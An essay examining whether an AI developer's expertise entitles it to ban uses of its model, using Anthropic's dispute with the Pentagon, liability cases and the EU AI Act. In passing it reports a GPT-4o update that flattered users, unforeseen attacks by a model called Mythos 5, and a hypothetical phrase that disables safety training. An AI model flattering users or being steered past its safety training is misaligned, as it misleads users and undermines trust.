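Anthropic's Dario Amodei drew this line himself while negotiating with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes an email of 15 January 2026 in which he said the company's proposed limits came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He added that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. But nobody can judge whether a use is safe from one kind of knowledge alone, and the argument from expertise tends to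 leave the second kind out:

1. The maker knows more than the user about how the product behaves.
2. This knowledge shows that some uses are too dangerous.
3. Whoever knows that a use is too dangerous may forbid it.
4. So the maker may forbid those uses.

The first premise, that the vendor knows the product best, is usually true at delivery but becomes less reliable over time. A hospital that has run a model on its own records for a year may know more than the developer about how the model handles them. Establishing the second premise often requires facts about the setting.

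The third premise is the weakest. General Motors had to warn the cars' owners because it knew the brakes were faulty, but that knowledge gave it no power to stop them from driving.

A maker therefore needs a reason why warning the customer would not be enough. It may have one if the people in danger are outsiders, who gain nothing from a warning in the customer's manual, or if the warning would itself be dangerous. For example, if a developer discovers a phrase that switches off a model's safety training, it can't print the phrase in the instructions, so it might have to restrict the model until it fixes the fault. In both cases, the justification for the ban depends on more than the maker's superior knowledge.

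### Warning the doctor and the technician

For prescription drugs, most American states follow the learned intermediary rule, under which a manufacturer normally meets its duty to warn by telling the prescribing doctor about the risks. The doctor then decides what to prescribe and what to tell the patient. The rule's name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), in which a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a manufacturer that had not adequately warned doctors about a drug that could damage patients' eyes.

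The rule depends on a doctor weighing the risks. In some mass vaccination campaigns no doctor did this, and courts held that the manufacturer had to make sure the warning reached patients. A company that offers the public a chatbot built on someone else's model is like the doctor only if someone there understands how the model fails and checks for those failures.

The sophisticated user rule excuses a manufacturer from warning people about dangers that their training should have taught them. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), an air-conditioning technician sued over a lung disease that he blamed on a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets very hot. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn him, because trained technicians could be expected to know about the gas.

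This rule fits new AI models badly. A general may be an expert in air defence, but no military training covers the particular mistakes of a model released last month. The developer should have to describe those mistakes even to an expert customer. Still, both rules only cover who has to speak, and neither lets a manufacturer forbid a use.

### A helicopter's escape hatch

The military version of this question reached the Supreme Court after a Marine helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast in April 1983. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the company that built the helicopter, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and because other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

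The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). By five votes to four, the justices held that state law can't make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment matched them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

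The majority reasoned that designing military equipment involves trading safety against effectiveness in combat, which is a decision for officials. If juries could second-guess it, contractors would raise their prices or refuse to build the design. The justices added the warning condition because a contractor would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about dangers. It might lose the contract if it disclosed one and would face no penalty for hiding it.

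*Boyle* treats the maker's knowledge as something officials need in order to decide well. Once a contractor has shared what it knows, it can leave the decision to them. This weakens the claim that expertise alone entitles a vendor to choose for them. It doesn't show that a vendor must supply whatever officials choose, because the case did not concern a contractor that wanted to refuse.

But an AI developer might not get *Boyle*'s protection. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer could still be liable. Anthropic adapts Claude for national-security customers, but if it doesn't build the model to the Pentagon's detailed specifications, the purchase looks more like an order for stock helicopters.

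The developer would have a better legal defence if officials had heard its warning and ordered the use anyway. In *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026), a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan sued a military contractor. The law firm Bracewell (2026) explains that the Supreme Court voted six to three to let state law apply, because state law does not conflict with federal law when the government neither required nor authorised the contractor's conduct. A developer that can't be sure who would pay for a disaster has a legitimate reason to want a ban in the contract. The government could remove that reason by agreeing to pay for any harm caused by uses it orders against the developer's advice.

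Justice William Brennan warned in his dissent that the government's approval might be a rubber stamp from an official without the expertise to notice a defect, and that the contractor would escape liability for even a blatant defect if it had missed it too. This problem is worse for AI. The duty to warn covers only what the supplier knows, so a developer that tests its model less has less to disclose.

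Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule. A contractor that had taken a real part in the design would be protected only if it had warned of the risks, described any safer designs it reasonably knew of, and received clear authorisation to go ahead. The majority thought this would discourage contractors from helping with designs. The rule would work better as a term in an AI contract, because the developer has already designed the model. The developer would list the known failures and the safer options, and a named official would have to accept the risk in writing.

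### The EU's instructions for use

The European Union's AI Act gives the maker's knowledge more legal force. It requires the provider of any system it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, to supply instructions for use. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the instructions must include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the limits of its performance.

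The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses the system, called a deployer, to follow those instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. A bank that ignores the instructions for a credit-scoring system would therefore break the law, whereas someone who ignores a ladder's label breaks no duty to anyone.

The Act also relies on what the deployer knows. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and representative. Deployers must also watch how the system performs. If they have reason to think that following the instructions could endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using the system and inform both the provider and the regulator.

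A customer can also use a system for something its maker never intended. Suppose a shop buys a program that sorts customers' emails by topic, and then uses it to rank job applicants. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The original company is no longer the provider, but it must help the shop comply by handing over technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The Act allows the new use but makes the shop responsible for showing that the system is fit for it.

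The original company has no duty to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. That seems fair to a small firm that sells an email sorter and wants nothing to do with hiring. But it rewards developers for broad bans, because a developer that forbids high-risk uses can keep what it knows about the product's failures to itself. Under *Boyle*, a contractor risks liability if it stays silent about dangers it knows of, whereas this exception lets any developer stay silent by adding a sentence to its terms. A better rule would let the developer refuse to help with the new use but require it to disclose the dangers it knows about.

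These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not have settled a European version of Anthropic's dispute.

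### Finding 3,000 people among 300 million

Suppose a security agency buys a system to search for people planning attacks. It screens 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are real targets. It catches 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

The system finds 2,970 targets and misses 30. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 299,997,000 people, or about 3 million. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a target, although a salesman could truthfully call the system 99 per cent accurate. The table compares this with a much better system and with a much shorter list of people to screen.

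| | Everyone, 1% wrongly flagged | Everyone, 0.01% wrongly flagged | A short list, 1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People screened** | 300 million | 300 million | 30,000 |
| **Real targets** | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| **Targets found** | 2,970 | 2,970 | 2,970 |
| **Innocent people flagged** | About 3 million | About 30,000 | 270 |
| **Flagged people who are targets** | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 11 | 11 in 12 |

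Even if the system were a hundred times better at clearing innocent people, it would still flag ten of them for every target. The original system works far better when used on a list of 30,000 suspects that contains all the targets. The maker may know the error rates, but these are the same in the first and last columns, so they don't explain the improvement. Only the agency knows how rare targets are among the people it plans to screen.

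The agency also knows what happens after the system flags someone. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each file, 3 million flags will take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 280 people. That review is expensive, but it does limited harm to the people flagged. If a flag automatically stops someone from boarding a plane, the system keeps 3 million innocent people off their flights.

The maker still has to explain more than the two percentages. Suppose the agency runs the flagged people through the system again, expecting the second pass to clear 99 per cent of the innocent ones. That works only if the errors are random. If the system flags people because they write in a particular dialect, it will flag the same people twice. The maker may know from its tests that the system does this, and that its figures came from clean, well-labelled data unlike the agency's.

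With both kinds of knowledge, an honest agency would probably abandon the first plan and consider the last. Another agency might understand the numbers and go ahead anyway, because most of the harm falls on the 3 million people. More expertise would not change its mind. A vendor could refuse to supply that agency, but the flagged people need a law or a court that protects them whichever vendor the agency chooses.

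### Was Claude too unreliable for weapons?

Anthropic based its ban on lethal autonomous warfare largely on what it knew about its product. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might be critical to national defence and did not object to them in principle. He also said that Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

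How reliable a model needs to be depends partly on the setting. Anthropic could measure how often Claude mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in test images, but the army knows how many buses use the road, how the enemy disguises its launchers and how often a tired soldier makes the same mistake. A model that is reliable enough to shoot down missiles over open sea might be too unreliable to use in a town. Anthropic's ban covered both settings, which made it clear but broader than a claim about one kind of failure could justify.

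The Pentagon also knew the product from testing each new Claude model before using it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these tests give the model requests that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. They could reveal failures the company had missed, but nothing in the ruling shows that the Pentagon had tested Claude for autonomous warfare.

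Amodei's claim also covered rival companies' models, which Anthropic knows less well than its own. He may still have been right, since the leading models have similar weaknesses. But Anthropic was a well-informed outsider to those models, and other experts could check or dispute the claim.

If reliability improved, the ban on autonomous warfare would lose most of its basis. It might not lapse altogether, because Amodei also said that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not exist today. It is up to the military and Congress to create some of these, such as rules on who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

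Evidence of unreliability also goes out of date because AI changes quickly, as Judge Katsas observed at the May hearing. This is a reason to tie a reliability limit to a particular model. Anthropic has released stronger models since Amodei made his claim in February, so he would need new evidence to repeat it. But a new model can fail in new ways, so the government can't assume that the old limit has lapsed just because a model is newer.

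Amodei's main objections to mass surveillance, which concerned democratic values and outdated law, would still apply if the model were better engineered. He also warned in his emails that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a smaller part of his case that engineers might be able to fix. A more accurate model would spare many of the innocent people in the screening example, but it would also build better files on everyone else.

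Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) nevertheless told the D.C. Circuit that Claude was "not safe" for either use. For weapons, it meant that an error could kill soldiers or civilians, which is a safety concern in the ordinary sense. For surveillance, it again objected to gaps in the law. The surveillance ban is therefore mainly a moral limit, and calling it safety presents a judgement about liberty as if it were an engineering judgement. Anthropic knows unusually well what Claude can infer from purchased location records, so Congress has good reason to consult it. But Anthropic has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow, so its better ground for that ban is its freedom not to take part.

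### How well developers know their own models

Developers have large gaps in their knowledge of their own models, as Anthropic showed when it failed to foresee Mythos 5's attacks. OpenAI had a milder surprise in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results.

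Outside evaluators can get quite different results from a developer's. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. When Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, ran it on the version OpenAI released the following April, the model solved about 10 per cent. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing time, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But customers received the version that scored 10 per cent, so a buyer who relied on OpenAI's figure would have expected too much.

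These failures weaken a developer's claims that a use is safe more than they weaken its warnings, so its expertise is a better reason to trust the warnings. When a developer reports a fault, it has usually seen the fault happen, and others can try to reproduce it. But a developer that says a use is safe is claiming that its tests would have found any serious problem, and the record gives less reason to believe that.

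A vendor usually gains by making its product sound reliable, so a warning that the product may fail is usually sincere. Anthropic's warning about weapons put its Pentagon business at risk, which is good evidence that the company meant it, though it could still have been wrong about how often Claude would fail. But a ban can be profitable if it reduces a developer's legal risk, protects its reputation or keeps out competitors, as with the common term that forbids customers to train rival models.

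Vendors' temptation to say too little is at least as serious. Hegseth viewed other vendors favourably because they had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those vendors might have had more reliable models, but they might also have tested less or not wanted to lose the sale. A buyer can't tell which explanation is right without asking every vendor for the same evidence, including the failures it found and the uses it never tested.
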